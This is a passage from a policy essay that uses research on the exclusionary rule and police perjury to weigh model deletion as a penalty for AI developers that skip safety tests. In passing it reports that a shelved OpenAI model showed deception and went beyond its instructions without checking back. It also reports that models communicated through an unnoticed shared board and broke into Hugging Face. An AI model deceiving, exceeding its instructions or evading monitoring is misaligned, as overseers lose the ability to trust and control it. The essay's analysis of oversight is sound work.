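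In New York, law students at Columbia University compared misdemeanor narcotics arrests in the months before *Mapp* with those in the same months a year later. According to Oaks, they found that arrests by the police department's Narcotics Bureau fell by half, from 1,468 to 726, while arrests by uniformed officers barely changed. The share of the Bureau's arrests in which officers said they had found the drugs hidden on the suspect fell from 35% to 3%, and the share in which they said the suspect had dropped or thrown the drugs rose from 17% to 43%. Officers can pick up what a suspect throws away without the legal justification they need to search someone's clothes.

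The students concluded that the police were making fewer illegal searches and lying about some of those they still made. Oaks objected that a fall in arrests doesn't show that the remaining ones were lawful. Still, the fall in the Bureau's arrests is hard to explain without *Mapp*, because it happened within a year and in a small, close-knit unit that commanders could retrain quickly.

### Suppression motions in Chicago

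Illinois courts had excluded illegally seized evidence since 1924, so the Chicago police had decades to get used to the rule. Oaks examined 12 days of cases from 1969 in the courts that handled gambling, narcotics and weapons charges. He found that 45% of gambling defendants, 33% of narcotics defendants and 24% of those accused of carrying concealed weapons went free after judges suppressed evidence. He argued that the police could have kept these figures much lower if they had been serious about obeying the law.

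Spiotto, a former student of Oaks, extended this work in *Search and Seizure* (1973). He found that motions to suppress became more common in Chicago's narcotics and gun cases between 1950 and 1970, and reasoned that they should have become less common if excluding evidence deterred the police.

This doesn't follow, because the number of motions depends on whether someone files them as well as on how officers search. During those years, the U.S. Supreme Court gave poor defendants a right to a lawyer, and more lawyers would mean more motions even if officers behaved as before. The drug trade had also changed. The court that handled narcotics cases had 288 narcotics defendants in all of 1950, while Oaks counted 457 in his 12 days.

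Chicago was also unusual because prosecutors there didn't review charges before the first hearing, so judges saw weak cases that prosecutors elsewhere would have dropped. In Washington, D.C., where prosecutors did review them, judges granted motions in only 4% of felony narcotics charges and 1% of felony weapons charges. Canon asked prosecutors and public defenders in 65 cities how often judges granted these motions. In three-fifths of the cities, they said 10% of the time or less. Spiotto's figure for Chicago in 1969 was 87%.

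The Chicago figures show that a police force can be subject to the rule for 45 years and still routinely search people illegally, though they don't show that exclusion fails everywhere. The officers' motives help explain this. Law students who studied the same courts in 1950 suggested that the police were using gambling raids to harass the operators. An officer who only wants to shut down a game for the night loses nothing when a judge later throws out the evidence. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick, who observed police in a California city in 1962 and 1963, found that officers paid attention to the rule when they wanted a conviction, and that they cared more about getting a conviction when the arrest was important.

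### The growth of search warrants

Police who stop searching illegally but still want evidence will need more warrants, so warrants are a more direct sign of compliance than arrests. Michael Ban, a political scientist, searched police and court records in Boston and Cincinnati. His figures, which Canon reprints, show a sharp change in the year of *Mapp*.

| Period | Warrants in Cincinnati | Warrants in Boston |
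|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 0 | 186 |
| 1960 | 7 | 267 |
| January to May 1961 | 3 | 150 |
| June to December 1961 | 25 | 538 |
| 1962 | 38 | 834 |
| 1963 | 100 | 940 |

The timing of this increase fit an effect of *Mapp*, unlike that of the drop in Baltimore's arrests. The increase also appeared in Cincinnati, where Oaks had found almost no sign of *Mapp* in the arrest figures. But Ban considered a hundred warrants a year very few for a large city, and almost all the police, prosecutors and judges he interviewed were hostile to the rule. He concluded that it had a patchy effect in Boston and almost none in Cincinnati.

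By the early 1970s, warrants were much more common. Canon sent questionnaires to police departments, prosecutors and public defenders in large cities, and the 80 cities that gave figures averaged 440 warrants a year. Before *Mapp*, the Minneapolis police had gone several years without obtaining any. Exact records from Detroit show 45 warrants in 1968 and 1,657 in 1972, and Los Angeles went from 207 to 999 over the same period.

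*Mapp* can't explain all of this increase. When Canon asked what had caused the growth since the late 1960s, respondents attributed an average of 55% of it to the rise in drug offenses and only 24% to court rulings. Canon argued that more drug crime explains why the police made more searches, but not why they sought warrants first. His point is fair, since New York's officers had searched for drugs before 1961 and rarely sought warrants.

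Canon also asked departments about their written or official policies. In 1967 or 1968, only 28% had policies limiting searches of premises during an arrest to the area within the suspect's reach. By 1973, four years after *Chimel* made this the law, 85% did. Thirty-eight departments gave court decisions as the reason for the change, and none gave any other. Court rulings clearly reached police headquarters, but a policy there doesn't prove that officers on the street followed it. Also, fewer than half the departments he contacted returned the questionnaire, and those that obeyed the law were probably more willing to reply.

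A warrant also does not prove that the search was well founded. The Constitution requires "probable cause" for a warrant, meaning good grounds to expect that the search will find evidence. Dripps (2010) suggests in *The 'New' Exclusionary Rule Debate* that the success rates of searches can be used to test whether the police face the right incentives. If officers find evidence much more often than probable cause requires, they may be holding back from lawful searches, and if they find it much less often, the penalties for bad searches are probably too weak.

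Capitol Fax's *Today's number 95 percent* (2020) reported the Chicago police department's own data on 6,855 warrants served at homes between 2016 and 2019, which showed that officers found no drugs in 95% of narcotics searches. A 5% success rate is very low, even though some suspects may have moved their drugs before the police arrived and courts have never set a percentage for probable cause. The officers had followed the required procedure and a judge had approved each search, but this did little to ensure that they searched the right homes. A regulator that counted completed safety tests could be misled in the same way, because an AI developer can run a required test so carelessly that it finds nothing.

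### What officers know and say they would do

For *The Exclusionary Rule and Deterrence*, Orfield (1987) interviewed narcotics officers in Chicago and reported that exclusion had led to changes in training and greater use of warrants. This supports Canon's view that court rulings caused some of the growth in warrants. Chicago was also where Oaks and Spiotto had found their worst figures. But narcotics officers depend on physical evidence, so they have more reason than most officers to care about losing it. They also had reason to describe their conduct favorably.

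Exclusion can deter an officer only from a search that he knows or suspects is illegal, so several researchers have tested how well officers know the law. *Line Police Officer Knowledge of Search and Seizure Law* (Memory and Smith, 1988) has the widest sample, 478 uniformed officers selected at random in 52 cities. The officers watched a video of common situations involving searches without a warrant and answered questions about the law. They had been trained on the subject, but the training had apparently not worked well.

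Heffernan and Lovely (1991), in *Evaluating the Fourth Amendment Exclusionary Rule*, surveyed officers in four northeastern departments. Even extensively trained officers misjudged whether an action was lawful about a quarter of the time. In at least one scenario, officers said they would conduct a search they believed to be illegal. Hypothetical answers may not match real conduct, but officers have little reason to exaggerate their willingness to break the law.

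These results show a limit on what exclusion can achieve, because officers who always tried to obey the law would still make many illegal searches by mistake. *Evaluating the Fourth Amendment Exclusionary Rule* nonetheless concludes that exclusion is the "least undesirable remedy" for ordinary violations and opposes a general exception for officers who make honest mistakes.

Timothy Perrin and three colleagues drew a much harsher conclusion in 1998, arguing that a rule can't deter people who don't understand it. They had surveyed officers in Ventura County, California, who got only 53% of the questions on searches right, though law students did hardly better, at 55%.

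Totten, Kossoris and Ebbesen (1999), in *The Exclusionary Rule*, challenged this reasoning, even though they disliked the exclusionary rule themselves. Two of the three were prosecutors in the same county. They pointed out that Perrin's group, in its survey, hadn't separated two opposite mistakes and had counted both as failures of the rule. An officer who wrongly believes a search is illegal, and so doesn't make it, has been deterred too much, while one who wrongly believes it is legal hasn't been deterred at all.

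They also noted that officers who scored well were no less likely to report that a court had suppressed their evidence, so the test may not have measured anything that mattered in police work. They added that the law deters most people from murder even though they couldn't define its degrees. Fewer than 20% of the officers surveyed said that the threat of suppression was of little or no concern in their work. This is evidence against the view that officers don't care about the rule, although they might have felt obliged to say that they did.

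Perrin's group and their critics agreed that much of the officers' trouble came from the law itself. California's guide for police officers had more than 200 pages on searches. When a New York judge gave a group of appeals judges the facts of two recent U.S. Supreme Court cases, most of them got both wrong. A duty to run a specified safety test before releasing a model could be far clearer, so the officers' poor scores are weak evidence of whether AI developers would understand their obligations.

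What officers do may also depend more on their department than on their knowledge of the law. In *Exclusionary Rule Legal Doctrine and Social Research on Constitutional Norms* (1986), Akers and Lanza-Kaduce gave confidential questionnaires to officers in one city. Questionable searches were related to department policy and to officers' moral views of the search, but not directly to the exclusionary rule. The rule could still have an indirect effect, since Canon found departments rewriting their policies because of court decisions. But that effect depends on police leaders knowing the law. In *Police Vehicle Searches Incident To Arrest*, Christopher Totten tested police chiefs on a 2009 decision that changed the rules for searching cars during an arrest, and found their knowledge "rather uneven".

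### How many cases prosecutors lose

If exclusion frees many guilty people, only a large deterrent effect can justify it. *Societal Costs of the Exclusionary Rule Revisited* (Nardulli, 1987) examined 2,759 Chicago criminal cases from 1983 and 1984, following the method of Nardulli's earlier research on mid-sized counties. Exclusion affected about 1.77% of the Chicago cases, compared with 0.69% in the mid-sized counties. In *Leon*, the U.S. Supreme Court cited a similar estimate that illegal searches led prosecutors to lose or drop between 0.6% and 2.35% of felony arrests, with a higher range for drug offenses. The majority argued that a small percentage can still be a large number of criminals.

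These figures are much lower than the ones Oaks found in Chicago in 1969, mainly because he looked only at offenses where the evidence usually comes from a search. Both sets of figures can be accurate, since people caught with heroin often have evidence to suppress and people accused of assault rarely do.

These losses could be low even if the police have not learned to obey the law. Judges may be refusing motions that they ought to grant. Of the 24 public defenders who answered Canon's question about this, ten described their local judges as very reluctant to suppress evidence. Prosecutors may also drop cases before anyone files a motion, and about a fifth of those Canon surveyed said they did so somewhat or very frequently. The studies of lost cases therefore show little about how many illegal searches exclusion prevents, though they are good evidence that it frees few defendants.

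### Crime after *Mapp*

The most surprising support for deterrence comes from two economists who used their results to criticize the rule. In *Effects of Criminal Procedure on Crime Rates*, Atkins and Rubin (2003) compared crime in the 24 states that *Mapp* forced to start excluding illegally seized evidence with crime in the 24 that already did. This design removes the effect of anything that raised crime equally in both groups, such as a national trend. According to the published results, which Dripps quotes, *Mapp* raised assault by 18%, robbery by 7.7%, burglary by 6.3%, car theft by 4.4% and larceny by 3.9%. In his summary of the paper, Rubin puts the increase in assault at 30% and says that most of the effect was in smaller cities.

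Atkins and Rubin attribute the rise in crime to the police making fewer searches and turning to methods they considered less effective. If this is right, *Mapp* changed police behavior a great deal. If officers had instead kept searching as before, crime could have risen only because courts were releasing more guilty people, or because criminals expected them to. Exclusion affects so few cases that this could hardly have produced 6% more burglary. Anyone who blames the rule for a large rise in crime therefore has trouble also claiming, as Burger did, that it had no effect on the police.

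Rubin later used these results in an opinion article to argue that Chief Justice John Roberts had understated the harm done by the rule, as Dorf on Law's *Exclusion or Damages* (2009) recounts. Dripps replies that part of the increase in crime may be due to the Fourth Amendment itself, much as Stuntz argued about freed defendants. The crime figures can't show how many of the abandoned searches were illegal and how many were lawful ones that officers had become afraid to make.

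There are also reasons to doubt that *Mapp* caused the increase. The states it forced to change included New York, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Ohio, which had many of the country's older industrial cities. If crime rose faster in those states during the 1960s for some other reason, it would be wrong to attribute the difference to *Mapp*. Atkins and Rubin found that crime had fallen in states that adopted the rule voluntarily, and suggested that those states were different to begin with. Dripps points out that the states that had resisted the rule may have been different too. They might have been the first to make drugs a priority, which would have taken officers away from burglaries and robberies.

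The pattern across offenses is odd as well. The largest increase was in assault, but Oaks had noted that assault cases rarely involve a motion to suppress. More fights might have turned violent because officers stopped searching people for weapons, but then weapons seizures should have fallen, and in Cincinnati they didn't. The increase may also partly reflect better records, since the figures count crimes that the police reported to the FBI, and many departments were retraining their officers around the time of *Mapp*.

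### How strong the evidence is

The evidence is strongest for changes in procedure and weakest for the thing the rule is meant to reduce.

| Possible effect of exclusion | Support | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Police obtain more warrants, and departments change their search policies | Well supported | Warrants rose soon after *Mapp* in two cities, and many departments later cited court rulings as their reason for changing policy |
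| Few criminal cases fail because of it | Well supported | Court records from several places agree, although losses are higher for drugs and weapons |
| It does little when officers don't want a conviction | Fairly well supported | Observers saw this directly, and illegal gambling raids in Chicago fit it |
| Police make fewer illegal searches | Weakly supported | New York's narcotics arrests suggest a large fall, but most of the Cincinnati figures don't |
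| Crime rises because police search less | Weakly supported | It rests mainly on one comparison of states that may have differed in other ways |
| The number of illegal searches it prevents | Unknown | Police rarely record illegal searches that find nothing |
| Whether it deters better than other penalties | Unknown | These studies didn't compare it with another penalty under similar conditions |

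The police studies give some reason to expect that the threat of losing a model would lead AI developers to adopt required procedures and write them into their policies, at least when they want to keep and sell the model. The studies give much less reason to expect that developers would carry out those procedures well. However, regulators could measure this better than researchers have been able to with the police, because they could require developers to record every safety test, including those that found nothing.

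## Who bears the loss, and how likely it is

Taking away a gain deters people only if they care about losing it and think the loss is likely. Excluding illegally obtained evidence seems to have affected New York's narcotics detectives more than Chicago's gambling squads, probably because the detectives needed evidence they could use in court, while a gambling squad could shut down a game without convicting anyone.

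### Why losing the case may not move the officer

Tonja Jacobi's *The Law and Economics of the Exclusionary Rule* (2011) builds on Burger's complaint that the prosecutor bears the loss from the officer's mistake, and argues that the two have different incentives. A prosecutor needs admissible evidence. An officer may care more about making the arrest or getting a gun off the street, and he has done both before any judge hears about the search.

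Suppose, for illustration, that four-fifths of a search's value to an officer comes from the arrest and the seized gun, and one-fifth from a later conviction. If a judge has a one-in-ten chance of suppressing the gun, exclusion takes away only 2% of that value on average. For a detective who cares mainly about convictions, the proportions might be reversed, but the loss would still be only 8%. These figures leave out the embarrassment of losing in court and prosecutors' annoyance, which may matter more to some officers than the lost conviction.

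In Jacobi's account, when exclusion makes one tactic less useful, officers can also switch to another, which may not be the one the courts intended. An officer without grounds for a search may apply for a warrant, but he may also press the driver to consent, or confiscate the drugs and let their owner go. A fall in one kind of illegal search is therefore worth less if another kind of abuse replaces it. Officers can also search as before and change their account of what happened.

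### Lying about the search

Orfield's earlier interviews with Chicago narcotics officers had suggested that exclusion improved police training. For *Deterrence, Perjury, and the Heater Factor* (1992), he also asked the city's judges, prosecutors and public defenders about police honesty. He concluded that officers invented facts in their reports and warrant applications to make it look as though they had probable cause. Interviewees estimated that police lied in 20% to 50% of hearings on whether a search was legal. These estimates were impressions, and public defenders have reasons to think badly of the police, but judges and prosecutors have fewer. Judges were also more reluctant to suppress evidence in "heater" cases, which attract heavy publicity.

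Wilson (2010), in *Improbable Cause*, examined 584 orders that federal judges in Kansas issued in 2008 and 2009, and found only 31 in which a defendant had accused the police of lying. In seven of these, the defendant had little or no evidence. In another 15, the evidence could have supported either side. Judges believed the police in 14 of those and decided the other without ruling on police honesty. In the remaining nine, the defendant had substantial evidence of a serious police error, if not a lie. Judges believed the police in six of those, disbelieved them in two and avoided the question in one. Excluding the seven weak accusations, judges who ruled on police honesty sided with the police 20 times out of 22.

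Wilson acknowledges that the police may have lied in only those two cases. She thinks it at least as likely that judges missed other lies, because earlier studies had found police perjury to be common. In 1994, a commission investigating corruption in New York reported that false testimony was so common in drug and gun cases that it had a name, "testilying".

Wilson gives an example inspired by one of the Kansas cases. A highway patrol officer stops a car on a hunch and finds cocaine. He knows that a judge will suppress it if he tells the truth, so he testifies that the driver twice veered onto the shoulder, which would have justified the stop. Suppressing the cocaine could lead him to stop only drivers who break traffic laws, but it could also lead him to lie more convincingly. Wilson points out that the result is absurd if deterrence is the only reason to exclude evidence. A court that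 expected officers to respond by lying better would have no reason to suppress the cocaine, even though the officer knowingly broke the law.

Perjury by officers reduces the chance that an illegal search leads to a loss. Harsher penalties can therefore offset part of their own deterrent effect, because an officer with more to lose has a stronger motive to lie.

### A developer in the officer's position

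Divided incentives are less of a problem in a company, because the company loses its own model and its chief executive has authority over both the staff who want to release a model and the staff who are supposed to test it. No one has that authority over both police officers and prosecutors, so a company can more easily make the responsible manager share the loss.

A company may skip a test even when doing so is against its interests, because the people who make the decision can have different interests from the company's. Suppose an executive receives a $5 million bonus for releasing a model on time, and has a 20% chance of losing $10 million in the value of her shares if a regulator later deletes it. If she can keep the bonus whatever happens, she expects to gain $3 million by skipping a test that would delay the release, even if the company expects to lose money. An engineer may have moved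 to a competitor by the time an order arrives. Investors can sell their shares before the violation becomes public, and those who keep them can lose only what they invested. A small company that would fail without a successful model therefore has less reason to fear an order that would bankrupt it.

A developer can also benefit from a model without selling it, just as the Chicago police could benefit from a raid without a conviction. Its staff can use the model to write code or run experiments, and strong test results can help it raise money. An order that only bars sales would not remove these benefits. If the law required outside testing before a "release", a developer might avoid the requirement by keeping the model for internal use or offering it to selected customers as a "preview".

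Lying is probably harder for a developer than for a patrol officer. In a dispute over a roadside stop, the only evidence may be the officer's and the driver's accounts. Training and testing a large model leaves computer logs and involves many employees, any of whom might reveal the lie. But the developer keeps the logs, and a regulator may need the developer's help to understand them.

The largest difference between suppressing evidence and deleting a model is timing. Courts usually suppress evidence before the trial at which prosecutors want to use it, but a model may earn money for months or years before a regulator acts. Deleting the model also doesn't remove what the staff learned from building it.

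### The arithmetic of a late and uncertain order

The earlier calculations assumed that a developer that gets caught loses everything it stood to gain. In practice, it will have collected part of the gain already. Let *G* be the gain from skipping a required step, *p* the chance that a regulator orders forfeiture, and *f* the share of the value that the developer still holds when the order arrives. Forfeiting only the gain costs the developer *p* × *f* × *G* on average, so it still expects to keep

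(1 − *pf*) × *G*.

The dollar figures, and the values of *p* and *f*, are illustrative throughout. Suppose skipping the step is worth $200 million, the chance of an order is 20%, and half of the value remains when it comes. Forfeiture then costs the developer an average of $20 million and leaves it with $180 million. To remove the rest, the regulator would also have to impose a fine whenever it caught a violation. Since it catches only one in five, the fine would have to be five times $180 million, or $900 million. In general, the fine has to be at least

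*G* × (1 − *pf*) / *p*.

The same expression can be written as *G*/*p* − *fG*. The regulator can reduce the necessary fine by at most *G*, here $200 million, by acting faster, but can reduce it by much more by catching more violations.

| Chance of an order (*p*) | Share of value left (*f*) | Gain left after forfeiture | Fine also needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | $180m | $900m |
| 20% | 90% | $164m | $820m |
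| 50% | 50% | $150m | $300m |
| 50% | 90% | $110m | $220m |
| 80% | 50% | $120m | $150m |

A skipped safety test may be an even harder case, because its main benefit is an earlier release. If the developer earns all of the extra money during those first weeks, *f* is zero for that gain, even though the model is still valuable. Forfeiture then takes away none of that gain, and the necessary fine rises to $1 billion.

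Deleting the whole model costs the developer more than it gained from the violation. Suppose a developer gained $200 million by skipping a required step, and the model was worth $2 billion at release. If the model has lost half its value by the time the order arrives, the developer loses $1 billion, five times its gain. But with a 20% chance of an order, the expected cost is only $200 million, so the developer breaks even on average.

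This also assumes that the developer can't replace the model. If it can build an equivalent for $500 million, including the cost of the delay, then deletion costs it $500 million instead of $1 billion. The expected cost falls to $100 million, and the developer gains $100 million on average by breaking the law. Deletion would deter it only if the chance of an order were above 40%.

With *V* as the model's original value and *R* as the full cost of replacing it, deletion therefore deters a violation only if

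*p* × (the smaller of *fV* and *R*) > *G*.

Anything that makes models lose value faster or makes them cheaper to rebuild weakens the threat.

### How fast a model loses value

OpenAI's releases in autumn 2026 show how quickly a leading model can be overtaken. The company launched GPT-6 Astra in September (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). It released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, less than twelve weeks later. According to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026), the newer model scored 5.2 points higher on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost.

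If customers can get slightly better work for a third of the price, a company with only the older model must cut its price by about two-thirds to compete. That would put *f* at no more than a third within three months. This estimate is too low in general, because customers take time to switch and one benchmark doesn't measure everything they pay for. But a regulator that needs a year to investigate can't assume that half of a model's value will be left.

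If a model lost half its value every year, about 3% would be left after five years. More time than that passed between Kogan's data collection and the FTC's order. If the model lost half its value every six months, only 0.1% would be left after five years, and *f* would be 50% only if the order came six months after release.

Models lose value quickly, so an order costs a developer more if it comes early, when the model is most profitable. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, describes the US government taking Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June 2026. If a model earned $2 billion evenly over a year, twenty days off the market would cost about $110 million. Deleting the same model once it was obsolete might cost the company less.

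### What it costs to build the model again

Cottier and colleagues found in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024) that the cost of the largest training runs had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016, and projected that it would pass $1 billion by 2027. This makes deletion look more threatening, since a developer might have to spend that much again.

But repeating an achievement is usually cheaper than reaching it the first time. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate still held, a developer could match a $1 billion training run for about $500 million eight months later. It would also avoid paying again for failed experiments, because its staff would remember what hadn't worked.

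OpenAI has shown how quickly a large developer can recover from giving up a model. On September 28, 2026, it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back. According to Gangwar, the model was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help.

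GPT-6.2 Astra came out 50 days after that announcement. Depending on when in October OpenAI had meant to release GPT-6.1 Astra, customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer for a new flagship model. If a model worth $2 billion earned that sum evenly over a year, a seven-week delay would cost about $270 million. That would leave $230 million of the example's $500 million rebuilding cost for training.

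The comparison probably understates how much a developer would lose under a deletion order. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra but didn't have to destroy it, so it could still use the model's weights and anything it had learned from testing them. It may also have started work on GPT-6.2 Astra before shelving 6.1. A strict order could forbid the developer to reuse the deleted model's weights or outputs, which would slow rebuilding. But OpenAI kept selling GPT-6 Astra while it recovered, and most developers under an order would also have an older model to sell.

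Losing a model may also set back a developer's research much less than its sales. In late November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay in pretraining the company's next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large collection of data. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, used its own model of AI progress to estimate that this would delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thought that was a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic's other research would continue meanwhile, so most of the work needed for the next advance would still get done.

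The same group expected more from Amodei's experiment with a waiting period, under which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop later ones. If the company did this throughout the period of rapid AI progress that the group expects, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model and estimated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126 days. They attribute these modest delays to researchers continuing to use the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

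These forecasts concern voluntary delays, and they don't independently confirm each other because they come from one forecasting model. But the same reasoning applies to deletion. A developer that loses its newest model can continue its research with the previous one, so a single deletion might cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in sales while setting back its capabilities by only a few days or weeks. That could still deter a company that cares mainly about revenue. It would do less to deter one that cares more about racing to develop more powerful AI than about current sales.

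### How violations come to light

Nobody has measured the chance that a developer that skips a safety process will lose its model, and the 20% in the example is a guess. For the developer to lose its model, someone has to discover the violation, the regulator has to prove it, and then a regulator or court has to order forfeiture. If the chances of these steps were 50%, 80% and 50%, the overall chance would be 20%. If discovery were certain, the overall chance would still be only 40%.

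How likely a violation is to be discovered depends a lot on what the developer did wrong. People whose data a company has taken may eventually find out, and journalists and a former employee played a large part in exposing Cambridge Analytica. But when a developer skips a test, there is no obvious victim to complain. If the model later causes serious harm, investigators may ask whether the developer tested it properly, but otherwise perhaps only the developer's employees will ever know.

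A developer can also overlook what its own systems are doing. For months, OpenAI trained models that had access to what was in effect a shared message board. According to *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the company detected this only after its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. This was a failure of supervision and doesn't show that OpenAI deliberately skipped a test. But if the company running the models noticed the problem only after a public break-in, a regulator that relied on visible accidents would probably miss many violations.

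GPT-6.1 Astra came to light differently, because OpenAI ran its own tests and acted on the results. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) gives the company credit for this but argues that a private company should not decide whether to release a potentially dangerous product. Outsiders might learn little about a less careful developer, because if it skipped the tests, there would be no bad results for it to hide or for an employee to leak.

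The threat of deletion may make violations harder to detect. A developer facing a $20 million fine might report its own mistake to gain leniency, but one that could lose a $2 billion model has a strong reason to keep quiet. Regulators may also hesitate to impose such a large loss, much as the judges Orfield studied did in heavily publicized cases. If either effect cut the chance of an order from 20% to 10%, a penalty twice as large would deter no better than the original.

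### Certainty against severity

Doubling the chance of a penalty raises the expected loss as much as doubling its size, but research on crime suggests that offenders respond more to the chance of getting caught. In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), a review of the evidence, the criminologist Daniel Nagin found much more consistent support for the deterrent effect of certain punishment than of severe punishment. He found little evidence that lengthening already long prison sentences deters many more crimes.

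Nagin found good evidence that the "certainty" of punishment deters crime when it means the chance that the police catch an offender, and in particular when more officers are put where crimes happen. He found much weaker evidence that the chance of conviction or imprisonment after an arrest deters crime. For AI, this is a reason to put more effort into discovering violations. It gives less support to the idea that regulators could make up for poor detection by ordering deletion in every case they found.

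Later work mostly agrees with him. *Criminal Deterrence* (Chalfin and McCrary, 2017) concludes that crime falls when there are more police, and finds weaker evidence that harsher sentences reduce it. Severity can still have some effect. California's "three strikes" law threatened people who already had two serious convictions with at least 25 years in prison for another felony. *Does Three Strikes Deter?* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2007) estimates that this reduced felony arrests among them by 17% to 20%, which is a small effect for such a large increase in punishment.

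Making punishment more certain has not reliably reduced crime either. Hawaii's HOPE program gave people on probation a short jail stay soon after each violation, such as a failed drug test. *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions* (Hawken and Kleiman, 2009) reported that in a randomized trial, HOPE participants were 55% less likely than the control group to be arrested for a new crime. But *Outcome Findings from the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment* (Lattimore et al., 2016) found no overall reduction in arrests in a trial of more than 1,500 people in four other states.

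Most of this research is about individuals who commit ordinary crimes, and companies may respond differently. Someone deciding whether to steal a car may not know the likely sentence and may give little thought to what happens in ten years. A large AI developer has lawyers who can estimate the size of a penalty, so severity should matter more to it. But its executives may give little weight to an order that would come after they leave. Schell-Busey and colleagues' review of research on corporate crime, *What Works?* (2016), found the most consistent effects where authorities combined several measures, which suggests that companies don't respond only to the size of a single threat.

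The case for making a penalty more likely, rather than harsher, is even stronger when the penalty is deletion, because a regulator can't go further than ordering the whole model destroyed. That order can cost the developer at most the model's remaining value or the cost of replacing it, whichever is smaller. In the example with a $500 million rebuilding cost, raising the chance of an order from 20% to 50% would raise the expected cost from $100 million to $250 million. That is more than the $200 million gain, so the violation would no longer pay.

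## How courts let in evidence after an illegal search

Courts can admit evidence even after finding that the police searched illegally. They do so if the police also obtained it lawfully (independent source), if the police would have obtained it lawfully anyway (inevitable discovery), or if its link to the illegality has become too weak (attenuation). Courts may also admit it when officers made an honest mistake. Each exception makes the police less likely to lose evidence because of an illegal search. How much this weakens deterrence depends largely on whether officers can tell beforehand that an exception will apply. An officer who knows that a court will admit whatever he finds risks very little by searching illegally, while one who can't predict this still risks losing the evidence, even if an exception later applies.

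### Entering first and getting a warrant later

Holmes had written in *Silverthorne* that the government could still prove facts it learned from an independent source. In the 1980s, the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether a warrant could count as an independent source if officers obtained it after entering illegally.

In *Segura v. United States* (1984), New York drug agents had been watching Andres Segura and Luz Colon for weeks when they arrested a buyer, who identified Segura as his cocaine supplier. Early that evening, a federal prosecutor told the agents that they probably couldn't get a search warrant until the next day and should secure the apartment in the meantime. At 11:15 p.m. they arrested Segura in the lobby, took him upstairs, and walked in when Colon opened the door. They saw a scale and other drug-dealing equipment. Two agents stayed in the apartment until the warrant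 came, about 19 hours after the entry. The search found almost three pounds of cocaine and more than $50,000 in cash.

The lower courts suppressed the equipment the agents had seen when they first went in, and the government did not contest this. The Supreme Court voted five to four to admit the rest. Chief Justice Burger reasoned that the agents had known everything in the warrant application before they entered, so the entry had contributed nothing to the later search. The trial judge had thought the entry might have contributed, because Colon could have removed the drugs if the agents hadn't occupied the apartment. Burger called this "pure speculation" and rejected the idea of a constitutional right to destroy evidence.

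Justice John Paul Stevens warned in dissent that the ruling gave agents "an affirmative incentive" to violate the privacy of the home. Burger disagreed. He wrote that agents with good grounds for a warrant had no reason to enter before getting one, and that doing so would risk having whatever they saw excluded from evidence.

*Murray v. United States* (1988) greatly reduced that risk. Federal agents were watching a warehouse in South Boston, and two vehicles that left it turned out to contain marijuana. Several agents then forced the warehouse door open with a tire iron. Nobody was inside, but they saw many burlap-wrapped bales. They left without touching anything, kept watch, and applied for a warrant without mentioning that they had already been inside. They got the warrant about eight hours after the entry, went back, and seized 270 bales of marijuana.

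This time the defendants were trying to suppress the very things the agents had seen during the illegal entry. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for a majority of four to three, held that the warrant could be an independent source even for these. The government should not profit from an illegal search, he reasoned, but it should not end up worse off than if the search had never happened. Prosecutors therefore have to convince the trial court on two points:

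- What the agents saw during the illegal entry did not prompt them to seek the warrant.
- No information from the entry influenced the judge who issued it.

The second point is fairly easy to check because the warrant application is in writing. Leaving the entry out of the application helps the prosecution, even though it looks like concealment, but it isn't always necessary. In a later case, the Justice Department's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* defended a search whose warrant rested partly on unlawfully obtained information, on the grounds that the remaining information was enough to justify the warrant.

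The first point is much harder to check, because it depends on what the agents would have done if they had not already entered. The trial judge had never explicitly found that they would still have sought a warrant, so the Supreme Court sent the case back to have this decided instead of ruling that the marijuana was admissible.

In his *Murray* dissent, Justice Thurgood Marshall explained how officers could exploit the ruling. Getting a warrant takes time, and the search may turn up nothing. An officer with good grounds for a warrant can therefore look inside first and apply only if he finds drugs. He leaves what he saw out of the application and later testifies that he had always meant to get a warrant. The defendant can do little except argue that the officer is lying. The agents in *Murray* had not begun a warrant application before they went in, and one supervisor said they had not even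 discussed one. Marshall wanted proof that didn't depend on the officers' word, such as an application begun before the entry.

Scalia thought an officer would be foolish to take this chance, because he would risk losing everything on the premises. Simple arithmetic shows when he would be right. Let *q* be the chance that there is nothing to find, *c* the cost of getting a warrant, *V* the value of the evidence to the officer, and *s* the chance that a court suppresses it because he looked first. Looking first pays if

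*q* × *c* > (1 − *q*) × *s* × *V*.

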